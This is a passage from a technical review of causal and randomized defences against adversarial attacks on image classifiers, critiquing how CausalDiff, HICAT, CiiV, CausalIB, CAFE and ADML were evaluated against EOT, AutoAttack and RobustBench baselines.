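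The results also depend on how well the attacks handled this optimization. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through all three steps, which is a serious attempt at a white-box attack. But the first two steps draw fresh random noise, and the attacks they list are the standard components of AutoAttack, not its version for randomized classifiers. They also ran BPDA + EOT, which replaces steps that are hard to differentiate with simpler approximations and, here, averages 20 gradients. CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy under this attack, over five points more than under standard AutoAttack. BPDA + EOT is meant for this kind of defence and should have been the stronger attack, so the 88.48% is probably due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence. They report the same pattern for DiffPure, an earlier purification method, with 81.40% accuracy under BPDA + EOT and 53.12%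 under AutoAttack.

StAdv left the accuracy of the version without purification unchanged at 91.21%. That score is as ambiguous as CiiV's under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The evaluation also used a random sample of 512 images, presumably because the method is slow, which gives the 83.01% a standard error of about 1.7 points. Classifying one image takes 4.97 seconds on an A6000 graphics card, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary large network. Classifying the full CIFAR-10 test set once with this method, one image at a time, would therefore take almost 14 hours, and each step of an attack would take longer.

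On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack (56.25%), but its accuracy on clean images was 65.62%, compared with 80.47% for the robust diffusion classifier. On German traffic signs, CausalDiff beat the best adversarially trained network by six percentage points under the l∞ attack, but by only 0.4 points, or two images, under the l2 attack.

### What adjusting for the background can remove

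If the background is related to the class, back-door adjustment seems the obvious remedy, because the background is visible. A made-up example shows what adjustment can achieve. Suppose a faint texture has no effect on whether a picture shows a dog, but the texture and the class both depend on the background and on which of two cameras took the picture. Each combination of background and camera has 100 pictures, and within each combination, texture and class are unrelated.

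| Background | Camera | Pictures with texture | Dogs | Dogs with texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | A | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Grass | B | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Indoors | A | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Indoors | B | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Dogs appear in 132 of the 200 pictures with the texture (66%) and in 68 of the 200 without it (34%). Someone who knows only these totals cannot tell that the texture is irrelevant, because the same totals would arise if it made dogs more likely. The back-door formula needs the share of dogs at each value of the confounder, which the totals don't include.

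Now suppose we know each picture's background but not its camera. Among the pictures with the texture, 106 of 140 on grass and 26 of 60 indoors show dogs. Both backgrounds are equally common, so the adjusted share of dogs is the average of 75.7% and 43.3%, or 59.5%. The adjusted share without the texture is 40.5%. Adjusting for background reduces the gap from 32 points to 19, and adjusting for the camera as well would reduce it to zero. A classifier corrected only for background would still gain from using the texture, and an attacker could still exploit this by adding the texture to an image.

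Adjustment is more convincing when people know how the images were produced. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) applies it to imaging processes whose important factors are often observable. The method estimates how a model's performance would change if every picture had been taken with a particular setting. It measures robustness but does not try to increase it.

*CausalCLIPSeg* (2025) describes a vision-language model that outlines the part of a medical image named in a text. Its causal graph includes a confounder that affects the image, the text and the correct outline, and can create a false association between background pixels and the outline. The method trains a masker to separate causal features from confounding ones, rather than adjusting for recorded values of the confounder. The masker and the rest of the model are trained against each other with a min-max loss,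 and "adversarial" refers to this training, not to attacked images.

### Front-door adjustment and the missing combinations

With a mediator M between image and label, the front-door formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′)

The inner sum combines the mediator value m with every other image x′, so the original image's confounders no longer influence the result.

*CausalFSFG* (2025) uses front-door adjustment to distinguish similar categories given only a few examples, and *Bridge* (2026) uses it to keep a model accurate on kinds of images absent from its training data. In *Bridge*, a linear approximation reduces the calculation to two averages, one of the mediator for the given image and one over other images. Both methods address changes in natural data rather than attacks.

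A defence would face two problems. First, if a network computes the mediator from the image, each image has exactly one value of m. The data therefore never pair image x′ with a different image's mediator, although the inner sum requires labels for such pairs. The network has to extrapolate, and adversarial examples tend to cause errors where it does. Second, the defender computes m from the attacked pixels, and averaging over other images does not repair a mediator that the attacker has changed.

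### HICAT: correcting for background during training

HICAT (High-Confidence Causally Aligned Training) estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call misleading background a spurious confounder, but they do not derive their correction from a causal graph or the back-door formula.

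Their starting point is UIAT, a form of adversarial training that also perturbs images in the helpful direction, to raise the network's confidence in the correct class. The outputs for these "inverse" images then serve as targets for the attacked ones, much as in CAFE. Luo and colleagues found that the helpful perturbations shifted the network's attention from the object to the background. Yet backgrounds can be useful. When they removed the background from 50 pictures of each ImageNet class, accuracy fell considerably for some classes and hardly changed or even rose for others. Their earlier method, DHAT, subtracted the background's whole contribution from the target. HICAT varies the amount:

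corrected logits = logits of the inverse image − w · logits of its background alone

Suppose an inverse image of a dog has logits of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", which gives "dog" a probability of 88% if there are no other classes. If the background alone has logits of 0.5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", subtracting those logits in full raises that probability to 97%. If the background's logits are instead 2 and 0.5, subtracting them lowers the probability to 62%. HICAT should therefore use a large w in the first case and a small one in the second.

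To choose w, HICAT first hides the object with noise and passes the result to a separate classifier. Let d be that classifier's confidence in the correct class for the full image minus its confidence for the background alone. The score b is

b = (s⁺ − s⁻) / (s⁺ + s⁻ + ξ)

where s⁺ is d if d is positive and otherwise zero, s⁻ is −d if d is negative and otherwise zero, and ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. A small network g then learns to predict b directly from the image, and w = (1 − g)/2.

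Only one of s⁺ and s⁻ can be above zero, so if ξ is tiny, b is almost exactly 1 or −1, whatever the size of the difference. If the confidence is 0.90 for the full image, b is about 1 whether the background alone scores 0.05 or 0.85. In the second case, the classifier is nearly as confident without the object, but HICAT would still leave the background in the target. The comparison shows whether the object helps, but testing whether the background helps would require removing the background, as the team did in its ImageNet experiment.

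The correction may also be rarer than it appears. The predictions of g have a correlation of 0.89 with b and a mean squared error of 0.035. At that correlation, the error must be at least about a fifth of the variance of b, so the variance is at most 0.17. Because the scores are 1 or −1, a variance this low means that at least about 96% of images have the same sign. That sign is presumably positive, since hiding an object usually lowers confidence, and HICAT subtracts almost nothing for those images.

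As with CAFE and ADML, the standard AutoAttack is a suitable test. The budgets are 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | AutoAttack | ImageNet, clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94% | 52.17% | 57.65% | 29.03% | 62.64% | 40.18% |
| DHAT | 83.95% | 53.10% | 59.14% | 30.17% | 65.90% | 41.70% |
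| HICAT | 85.92% | 54.56% | 62.38% | 31.24% | 67.12% | 42.85% |

HICAT gains between 1.1 and 1.5 points over DHAT under attack, and it also improves clean accuracy on all three datasets. The gains are modest but consistent, and training takes only about 3% longer per epoch than UIAT. However, HICAT's team trained the baselines itself, and its AWP baseline scored 51.90% on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues had measured 56.8% for AWP with the same architecture in their work on ADML, and that figure is higher than HICAT's score.

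Fixing w at 0.5 for every image gave 52.99% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and using one weight per class gave 53.73%. Adapting w to the image therefore seems to help. But these comparisons don't include a run with w = 0 for every image and everything else unchanged. If HICAT does leave most targets unchanged, such a run might do nearly as well.

The best evidence that background matters is that HICAT becomes more accurate when its masks separate object from background better. By default, HICAT locates the object with Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that most influenced a classifier's decision. Replacing Grad-CAM with SAM, a dedicated segmentation model, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.56% to 56.10% and clean accuracy from 85.92% to 87.42%. Even with the better masks, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 31 points. Some of that loss may come from associations that the masks miss, like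 the camera in the example. More of it may come from brittle features of the object itself, which correcting for background does not remove.

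## Testing randomized defences with attacks that average over the randomness

CAFE, ADML and HICAT change only the training, so an attacker faces an ordinary network that always gives the same output for the same image. CiiV draws new masks and noise every time it classifies an image. A gradient attack on CiiV can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the randomness sends the attack in poor directions, and robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

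### What averaging does for an attacker

Behind a randomized classifier there is a fixed one. If T(x) is the image after a random change and f is the network, *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines the classifier as the average output

F(x) = E[f(T(x))]

which doesn't vary from run to run. A defender approximates it with a few draws of T. An attacker who computes one gradient from one draw gets a noisy estimate of the direction that would fool F. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces this estimate with an average over m draws. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, write the PGD step with EOT as

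x ← x + α · sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y) )

where t₁ to tₘ are separate draws of the random change and α is the step size. As in ordinary PGD, the attacker then moves the image back inside the budget. AutoAttack's version for randomized classifiers uses m = 20, and *Stochastic Security* gives 10 to 30 as the usual range.

As a made-up example, suppose that raising a certain pixel value increases the loss with a true slope of 0.2, and that each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign only 58% of the time. If the slope stays constant as the image changes, PGD moves the pixel value in a random walk that drifts slightly in the right direction and stays within 8/255 of the original value. The last column shows where the pixel value ends up on average after many steps.

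| Gradients averaged per step | Step size | Steps in the right direction | Average shift, share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/255 | 58% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.5/255 | 58% | 83% |
| 20 | 2/255 | 81% | 93% |

With one gradient per step and a step size of 2/255, the attack levels off at about half its possible strength, and running it longer does not help. Smaller steps make it stronger, because each pixel value then depends on many past gradients instead of the last few. An attacker can therefore average over random draws within each step or over many small steps.

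### Random defences that attackers have broken

EOT became a standard tool in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it to break early defences that transformed or rescaled images at random. According to Gao and colleagues, defenders responded with more randomness but tested it with attacks that were weaker than they realized. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented 13 recent defences, not all of them randomized, whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. One of their lessons in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason for including it.

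Gao and colleagues found that attacks on five broken defences still worked without EOT, although people often took these results to mean that an attacker needs it. They repeated the attacks with one gradient per step (m = 1), more steps in some cases, and usually a smaller step size, and all five succeeded on at least 96% of images. For random rescaling, an attack with 200 gradients had the same 100% success rate as the original with 30,000. A defence that rotated each ImageNet picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees also failed completely, whether the attacker took 50 steps with one gradient each or 10 steps with five.

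EOT did help when the randomness was stronger. Gao and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a noise level of 0.25, PGD without EOT did well with enough steps. At 0.5, they compared two attacks using 1,000 gradients each. PGD with EOT, which ran for 100 steps with ten gradients per step, succeeded in 40.3% of targeted attacks, while PGD without EOT, which ran for 1,000 steps with one gradient per step, succeeded in 34.8%.

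Using EOT doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) applies randomly chosen image transformations in random order, with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT's designers tested it with BPDA and EOT, the combination that CausalDiff's evaluation also used. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed that the BPDA attack was ineffective and had probably overstated BaRT's robustness. They then tuned a defence of this type to be as strong as they could make it, but their own attack showed that it was not robust on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training with the new attack greatly improved the defence. That result is encouraging for combining CiiV with adversarial training, but both the training and the testing used an attack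 designed for the randomness.

### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also argue that training a network to tolerate random preprocessing weakens the defence. Random changes lower accuracy on clean images, so the defender trains the network on randomly changed images to recover it. But if the network then gives the same answer with and without the random change, the change no longer affects an attack.

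Their toy problem has two equally common classes. A single input x is normally distributed with a variance of 1, around 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The defence adds noise with an average of 1, which shifts the inputs as well as blurring them. The table gives the results of their formulas for noise with a variance of 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5.

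| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, original classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted for the shift | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Adjusted classifier, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noise seems to help at first but the benefit disappears as the defender recovers accuracy. CiiV's definition of robust accuracy counts all test images, and by that measure the noise never helps in this example. The defended classifier keeps a larger share of its correct answers only because it had fewer correct answers before the attack.

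Experiments on Imagenette showed the same conflict. Fine-tuning a network on BaRT's transformations raised its clean accuracy above 90% but also brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Fine-tuning also made randomized smoothing much weaker, although some protection remained.

This doesn't settle the question for CiiV. The toy problem has only one feature, so training with noise can't teach the classifier to prefer a sturdier one. Images have many features, and strong noise may make a network rely on large shapes that a small perturbation barely affects. CiiV's consistency loss trains the network to ignore its own randomness, which should reduce robustness if the robustness came only from erratic predictions. On CIFAR-100, the loss instead raised accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly five points. This is evidence for CiiV, provided the attack was equally effective against the networks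 trained with and without the loss.

### Repeated attempts and fixed seeds

Randomness also helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If a network has a 10% chance of misclassifying an image each time, the probability that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A deterministic network would give the same answer all 20 times. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this advantage the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). The attacker needs only the predicted label, not gradients.

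Voting over noisy copies of an image helps to some extent. With two classes and 15 copies, if the classifier has a 10% chance of getting each copy wrong, the vote will almost never be wrong. If a perturbation raises that chance to 45%, the vote will be wrong 35% of the time, and an attacker who tries 20 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. Even with 100 copies per prediction, randomized smoothing was less robust to repeated attempts than a version that always used the same noise.

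Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a deterministic version of any randomized defence, made by resetting the random seed before every prediction. Under PGD attack, randomized smoothing had practically the same accuracy with fixed noise as with fresh noise once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image. They concluded that its measured robustness came from combining predictions for several nearby images rather than from unpredictability.

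DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, kept 88% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness survived without randomness. But the jump from 67% to 83% is suspicious, because an attacker who knows both patterns can average their gradients exactly. Some of the increase may be real, since a perturbation now has to work with either pattern. The rest probably arose because the attack received a different gradient at each step.

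A deterministic defence also allows a direct check for gradient masking. Lucas and colleagues test a grid of points in a slice of the space around an image, with one to six dimensions, and check whether PGD, restricted to the same slice, finds adversarial examples where the grid does. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable. With k-winners-take-all, a defence that other researchers had already broken, one run found 63% and the grid found 95%, because the gradients often led PGD away from the adversarial examples.

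### How strong were the attacks on CiiV?

Tang and colleagues followed a published checklist for testing defences. They ran AutoAttack, increased the perturbation budget until accuracy collapsed, extended PGD until accuracy stopped falling, and added gradient-free attacks. They don't mention EOT. They describe ε as AutoAttack's only parameter, so they presumably ran the standard version, which computes one gradient per step.

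The noise in that gradient depends on the number of masks per prediction, which the October version does not specify. The attack already had most of the benefit of EOT if each prediction used 15 masks with fresh noise for each, but little if it used only one or two.

The standard version can also make a randomized network look less robust than it is, because the attack may count a chance misclassification as a success. *Stochastic Security* says attackers should average over enough draws to approximate F before they declare success. The errors bias measured robustness in opposite directions, and CiiV's published scores don't show which is larger.

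Averaging could be unreliable against CiiV's June version because its substitute slope is 1/|x + ε|, where x is a pixel value and ε is the exposure noise. Values of x + ε between 0.001 and 0.01 are a tenth as common as values between 0.01 and 0.1, but their slopes are ten times as steep, so both ranges contribute equally to the average. Each smaller range adds the same amount again, so the average has no finite limit. A few draws with very steep slopes will dominate any average, whether it comes from EOT or from CiiV's own masks. An attacker should replace the slope with 0.56, the rate at which the average response rises, and then average over draws. Running AutoAttack's randomized version on the unmodified layer may not be enough.

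CiiV was more robust than an adversarially trained network under ten-step PGD, but less robust when Tang and colleagues ran PGD for many more steps. They suggest that the adversarially trained network benefited from having seen adversarial examples in training. That may be true, but it had the same training when CiiV beat it in the ten-step test. More steps also average out more gradient noise, which would weaken CiiV and leave a deterministic network largely unaffected. The levelling off at about 100 steps is weak evidence that the attack had reached its full strength, because the attack with a fixed step of 2/255 in the random-walk example also levels off, at 47% of the budget.

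If a defence works only by making gradients unreliable, an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients should succeed against it. Tang and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates gradients by changing all pixels in random directions and comparing the outputs. They also tried Gaussian noise, uniform noise, and a brute-force search that keeps the most harmful of 100 noisy images. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one.

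| CIFAR-10, budget 16/255 | Clean | Gaussian noise | SPSA | Best of 100 noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.42% | 72.05% | 68.60% | 35.77% |
| Randomized smoothing | 83.44% | 83.22% | 83.35% | 82.97% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 86.47% | 86.75% | 85.60% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.94% | 82.49% | 82.59% | 77.33% |

SPSA reduced CiiV's accuracy by 0.14 points, or 14 images. But it left even an undefended network with 68.60% accuracy, while AutoAttack brings that network to 0% with half the budget. SPSA was barely stronger than Gaussian noise and far weaker than the brute-force search. It was weak because it ran for 20 steps with a batch size of 16, which presumably means 320 random directions for 3,072 pixel values. It also measured slopes with changes of 0.1, or about 25/255, which lie outside the budget. Surviving an attack this weak doesn't show whether a network is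 robust or hides its gradients.

Randomness weakens such attacks further, because two outputs may differ due to a change in the mask rather than the image. *Beware the Black-Box* cites an earlier claim that randomization is the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. A fair test of CiiV would need many more queries, each averaged over masks.

The brute-force column shows that CiiV tolerates random noise very well, as expected of a network trained with so much of it. If an error on any of the 100 noisy images counted as a successful attack, the column might also show that CiiV's predictions rarely change between draws. If the team instead picked the worst image and classified it again, the column contains little information about repeated attempts.

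### Two explanations for the effect of noise draws

The table gives CiiV's accuracy in the October experiments on CIFAR-10 for different values of N, the number of exposure-noise draws per output. The second column converts the noise into the Gaussian noise that would blur a mid-grey pixel by the same amount. The conversion uses the June formulas and assumes separate draws for every pixel value and both responses.

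| Draws (N) | Equivalent Gaussian noise | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack l∞ | AutoAttack l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 82.44% | 59.17% | 57.25% | 78.16% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 85.84% | 55.01% | 48.36% | 81.36% |
| 3 (default) | 0.31 | 86.89% | 50.75% | 43.23% | 82.48% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 87.71% | 48.39% | 40.14% | 83.06% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 88.29% | 46.35% | 37.87% | 83.92% |

Tang and colleagues believe that a small N suppresses more confounding patterns. Noise removes information, and it should remove faint textures before large shapes. The loss of clean accuracy at N = 1 fits this explanation, because the network has less information to use.

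Noisy gradients would also produce the pattern in the l∞ column. The equivalent noise ranges from 0.24 to 0.53, almost exactly the range over which Gao and colleagues found that EOT became useful. They used ImageNet images, which are larger, so independent noise averages out over more pixels. EOT may therefore matter at lower noise levels on CIFAR-10.

The difference between the two l∞ attacks supports this explanation. AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 8.5 points more than ten-step PGD at N = 5, but by only 1.9 points more at N = 1. AutoAttack adjusts its step size, uses a better loss and runs for longer, which should help against any network with usable gradients. The smaller gap at N = 1, where the noise is strongest, suggests that the noise was interfering with the attack. It could also mean that PGD had already found most of the adversarial examples there. An attack that averages over several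 hundred draws, with the corrected slope, would show which explanation is right. If accuracy at N = 1 stayed near 57%, the noise really would have made the network more robust than adversarial training did.

The l2 results are odder, because the attack lowers CiiV's score by 4.3 to 4.7 points at every value of N. Reducing the noise by more than half made the l∞ attack far more successful but did not help the l2 attack. If the noise made CiiV robust to l2 attacks, one would expect its l2 score of 82.48% to fall as the noise was reduced. An attack whose search fails at every noise level, except on a few images close to the decision boundary, would also produce this flat pattern.

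The score also lacks a suitable comparison, because Tang and colleagues don't include a network trained on l2 perturbations. RobustBench has a separate ranking for the l2 budget of 0.5, and the networks in it that were trained for that budget would be a better comparison for CiiV's ResNet-18.

Hua and colleagues re-implemented CiiV but don't mention EOT either, so their results don't settle the question about gradients. An easy first check would be to hold the masks and the exposure noise fixed and measure accuracy under attack. A small drop in accuracy would suggest that CiiV's robustness doesn't depend on unpredictability. A large drop would not prove gradient masking, since an attacker can tailor a perturbation to known noise.

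### Applying the same questions to CausalIB

CausalIB adds its noise in the last layer, so the noise doesn't pass through the rest of the network as CiiV's does. If only a linear classifier follows, the noise changes the gradient only through the predicted class probabilities. Averaging over the noise also takes little compute, because an attacker can run the image through the earlier layers once, draw the feature noise a thousand times, and repeat only the final calculation. An even simpler attack would remove the randomness by setting every feature to its mean, then test the resulting images on the noisy network. Hua and colleagues report neither attack.

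Their checklist doesn't vary the number of noise draws, and they ran its test with very large budgets only on MNIST. The attack they call adaptive is a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST it lowered an undefended network's accuracy only from 95.11% on clean images to 88.92%, the same weakness SPSA had in the CiiV experiments, so CausalIB's 96.55% under this attack is no evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the undefended network's accuracy to 1.28%, so CausalIB's score there is more informative.

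Gradient noise is therefore probably a smaller problem for CausalIB than for CiiV. The uneven loss surfaces that Korshunova and colleagues found in bottleneck models are a larger concern, and averaging over feature noise would not remove them.

### What a proof adds

Randomized smoothing is the exception among these methods because part of its robustness does not depend on the strength of anyone's attack. In the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, the network classifies many copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the most common class. If that class has a probability of at least p under the noise, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

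R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 · 1.28 = 0.32.

This guarantee is useful against l2 attacks but weak against l∞ attacks. An l2 length of 0.32, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows a change of only 1.5/255 in each. To cover every l∞ perturbation of up to 8/255, the radius must be 1.74. With σ = 0.25, a radius that large requires the noisy network to choose another class at most about twice in a trillion draws.

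The guarantee also depends on how many copies the defender classifies, because the defender uses them to estimate p. Tang and colleagues used ten copies in their comparison. Even if all ten agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.501, which gives a radius of less than 0.001. If 100 copies all agree, the bound rises to 0.933 and the radius to about 0.37. Smoothing's 40.10% under AutoAttack in that comparison is therefore an empirical result, like CiiV's 43.23%, and the same questions about noisy gradients apply to it.

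Lucas and colleagues point out that fixing the seed removes the guarantee, because an attacker can then optimize against the known noise instead of every possible draw. But they found that with at least five copies, PGD was no more successful against the fixed version. A defender can't have both the proof, which requires fresh noise, and the protection against repeated attempts that a fixed seed provides.

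Tang and colleagues offer no such proof for CiiV, but a simple one follows from the June formulas. With three draws, each pixel value produces six random responses, three ON and three OFF. If an attacker changes the value by d, each response changes with probability at most d/1.8. The probability that the network's input changes at all is therefore at most 6/1.8 times the sum of all the pixel changes. If the network chooses the correct class with probability 0.9, that class keeps its majority as long as this bound stays below 0.4, which means the pixel changes must total less than 0.12. A perturbation of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image totals about 96, far above this limit.

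## Gains and costs compared with ordinary adversarial training

The CAFE and ADML papers are by the same three researchers and from the same year. Both test plain adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255. Kim and colleagues got 43.0% accuracy in the CAFE paper, and Lee and colleagues got 49.5% in the ADML paper. CAFE added 3.2 points to the 43.0% baseline, about half the difference between the two baselines.

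### Baselines that differ between papers

Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack without and with the causal term.

| CIFAR-10 | CAFE paper | ADML paper |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 43.0% → 46.2% | 49.5% → 55.6% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 46.1% → 46.7% | 50.7% → 55.9% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 45.5% → 46.2% | 50.8% → 56.2% |
| ResNet-18, AWP | 46.9% → 47.8% | 54.0% → 59.7% |
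| VGG-16, plain adversarial training | 40.7% → 42.7% | 46.3% → 54.5% |
| VGG-16, AWP | 42.6% → 43.5% | 51.0% → 57.5% |

In every row, the difference between the baselines is larger than the gain from CAFE. The weakest ResNet-18 baseline in the ADML paper scored 49.5%, higher than the best ResNet-18 result with CAFE, which was 48.5% in combination with HELP.

The training attack can't explain this, because both papers used ten PGD steps of about 0.0072 each. Both also trained for 120 epochs with a cyclic learning rate, but Kim and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 and Lee and colleagues set it to 0.5. Lee's team also used early stopping, which means keeping the network from an earlier epoch, before it starts to overfit. The CAFE paper doesn't list early stopping among its training settings.

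In a third measurement, from the CiiV paper, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 43.18%, almost the same as Kim's. Tang and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.1 and don't mention early stopping in their training details. They report cutting the learning rate tenfold at epoch 10 of 110, and adversarially trained networks often begin to overfit after such a cut. The two low baselines may therefore both come from overfitted networks. However, the learning rate differs along with early stopping, so these figures can't separate their effects.

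If overfitting held back CAFE's baselines, part of CAFE's gain may be robustness that early stopping alone would have recovered. Consistent with this, CAFE adds 3.2 points to plain adversarial training but only 0.9 to AWP, which is designed to make robustness carry over better to new images. ADML adds similar amounts to both (6.1 and 5.7 points), so overfitting is less likely to explain its gains.

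ADML has a different problem with its baseline. It trains for ten extra epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and the description of the experiments doesn't indicate that the baselines did too. A short final phase at a low rate can by itself improve an adversarially trained network, especially if early stopping chose a network from before the rate fell. The ablations suggest that this effect is small, since the altered versions of ADML presumably had the same ten epochs and gained at most 1.5 points on ResNet-18. Still, the obvious control would be to train each baseline for ten more epochs with its own loss, which would take little compute.

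The ADML paper cites CAFE but doesn't include it in its main comparison tables. The same people wrote both papers, so they could probably have run both methods from the same baselines.

Larger networks show the same spread, as in the AWP baselines of the HICAT and ADML papers. Kim and his co-authors measured 50.1% for AWP without any causal term on WideResNet-34-10. The network of that size from the original AWP paper scores 56.17% on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Adding CAFE raised Kim's result to 51.1%, still five points below the original AWP network.

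### Standing on RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard is useful for this comparison because its reference scores don't depend on how well one team trained its own baselines. In early April 2026, none of the causal defences appeared among the 99 rows of its CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 budget or the 38 rows of its CIFAR-100 list.

RobustBench does not accept classifiers that use randomness or run an optimization loop when they make a prediction. This excludes CiiV and CausalDiff, and also CausalIB if it draws noise at test time, so their absence from the leaderboard does not indicate their quality. CAFE, ADML and HICAT all produce ordinary deterministic networks that could be listed.

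The table compares networks of about the same size, each a ResNet-18 or a close variant. The rows marked "leaderboard" show various forms of ordinary adversarial training.

| CIFAR-10 | Added training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training (leaderboard) | None | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| CiiV | None | 86.89% | 43.23% |
| HELP with CAFE | None | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Best without added images (leaderboard) | None | 85.71% | 52.48% |
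| CiiV with PGD adversarial training | None | 81.35% | 54.21% |
| Best with synthetic images (leaderboard) | 100 million | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| AWP with ADML | None | 84.0% | 59.7% |

CiiV tied with adversarial training in its own paper. With its default settings, however, it is nine points below the best comparable network on the leaderboard, even if we accept its score despite the doubts about noisy gradients. With a single noise draw it scored 57.25%, higher than that network, but the doubts are greatest for this setting. On CIFAR-100, the best ResNet-18 on RobustBench reaches 27.67% under AutoAttack and 65.45% on clean images, against 23.05% and 58.88% for CiiV. The best CAFE network of this size is four points below the leaderboard's best on CIFAR-10 and is also less accurate on clean images.

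ADML is the exception, and its figure is so high that it needs an independent check. The highest RobustBench score without added images, real or synthetic, is 58.09%, from a WideResNet-34-20. If ADML's figure is right, a ResNet-18 trained with AWP and ADML would beat both that much larger network and a network of its own size trained on 100 million synthetic images. Even the AWP baseline in the ADML paper, at 54.0%, is above the best ResNet-18 trained without added images.

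The baseline results are some evidence that the evaluation was sound. Lee and colleagues report 88.2% clean accuracy and 61.0% under AutoAttack for HAT, a defence trained with synthetic images, and the leaderboard lists 88.16% and 60.97% for the same architecture. Their figure for SCORE, another such defence, is within 0.1 points of the leaderboard's. After ten epochs of further training with ADML, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 67.5% for HAT and 68.0% for SCORE. If AutoAttack measured the baselines correctly, it probably didn't become much weaker after this training, although ADML changes the loss and so could change the gradients.

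MeanSparse, another add-on, shows why even deterministic networks need independent testing. It inserts an extra operator into an adversarially trained network. Added to the top network on RobustBench, it raised the score under standard AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the operator then reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network. The same reversal happened with a second network on CIFAR-10 and a third on CIFAR-100. CAFE and ADML leave no special operator in the network, so there is less in it to interfere with standard attacks. But a gain of a point or two under AutoAttack is still too small to rely on, because an adaptive attack can remove it.

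### How adversarial training scales

A team with spare computing power could use it for a larger network or more training images instead of a causal term. Four papers with entries on RobustBench used extra training images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used 1 million synthetic images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 20 or 50 million, depending on the network. The leading entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million.

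The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and how many times wider it is than the basic design. Each cell shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack on record.

| Synthetic images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Larger still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2021) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% | 64.58% (106-16) |
| 100 million (2021) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% | – |
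| 20 million (2023) | – | 67.31% | – | – |
| 50 million (2023) | – | – | 70.69% | – |
| 300 million (2024) | – | – | – | 73.71% (94-16) |

Going from 1 million to 100 million images added only two or three points. Going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, added about three. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. WideResNet-28-10 scored four points higher with 20 million images from a newer generator than with 100 million older images, though the training recipes may have differed in other ways too.

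The leading network has roughly ten times as many weights as WideResNet-28-10. It is 93.68% accurate on clean images, so the attack still lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. It still ranked first in early April 2026, nearly two years after its publication.

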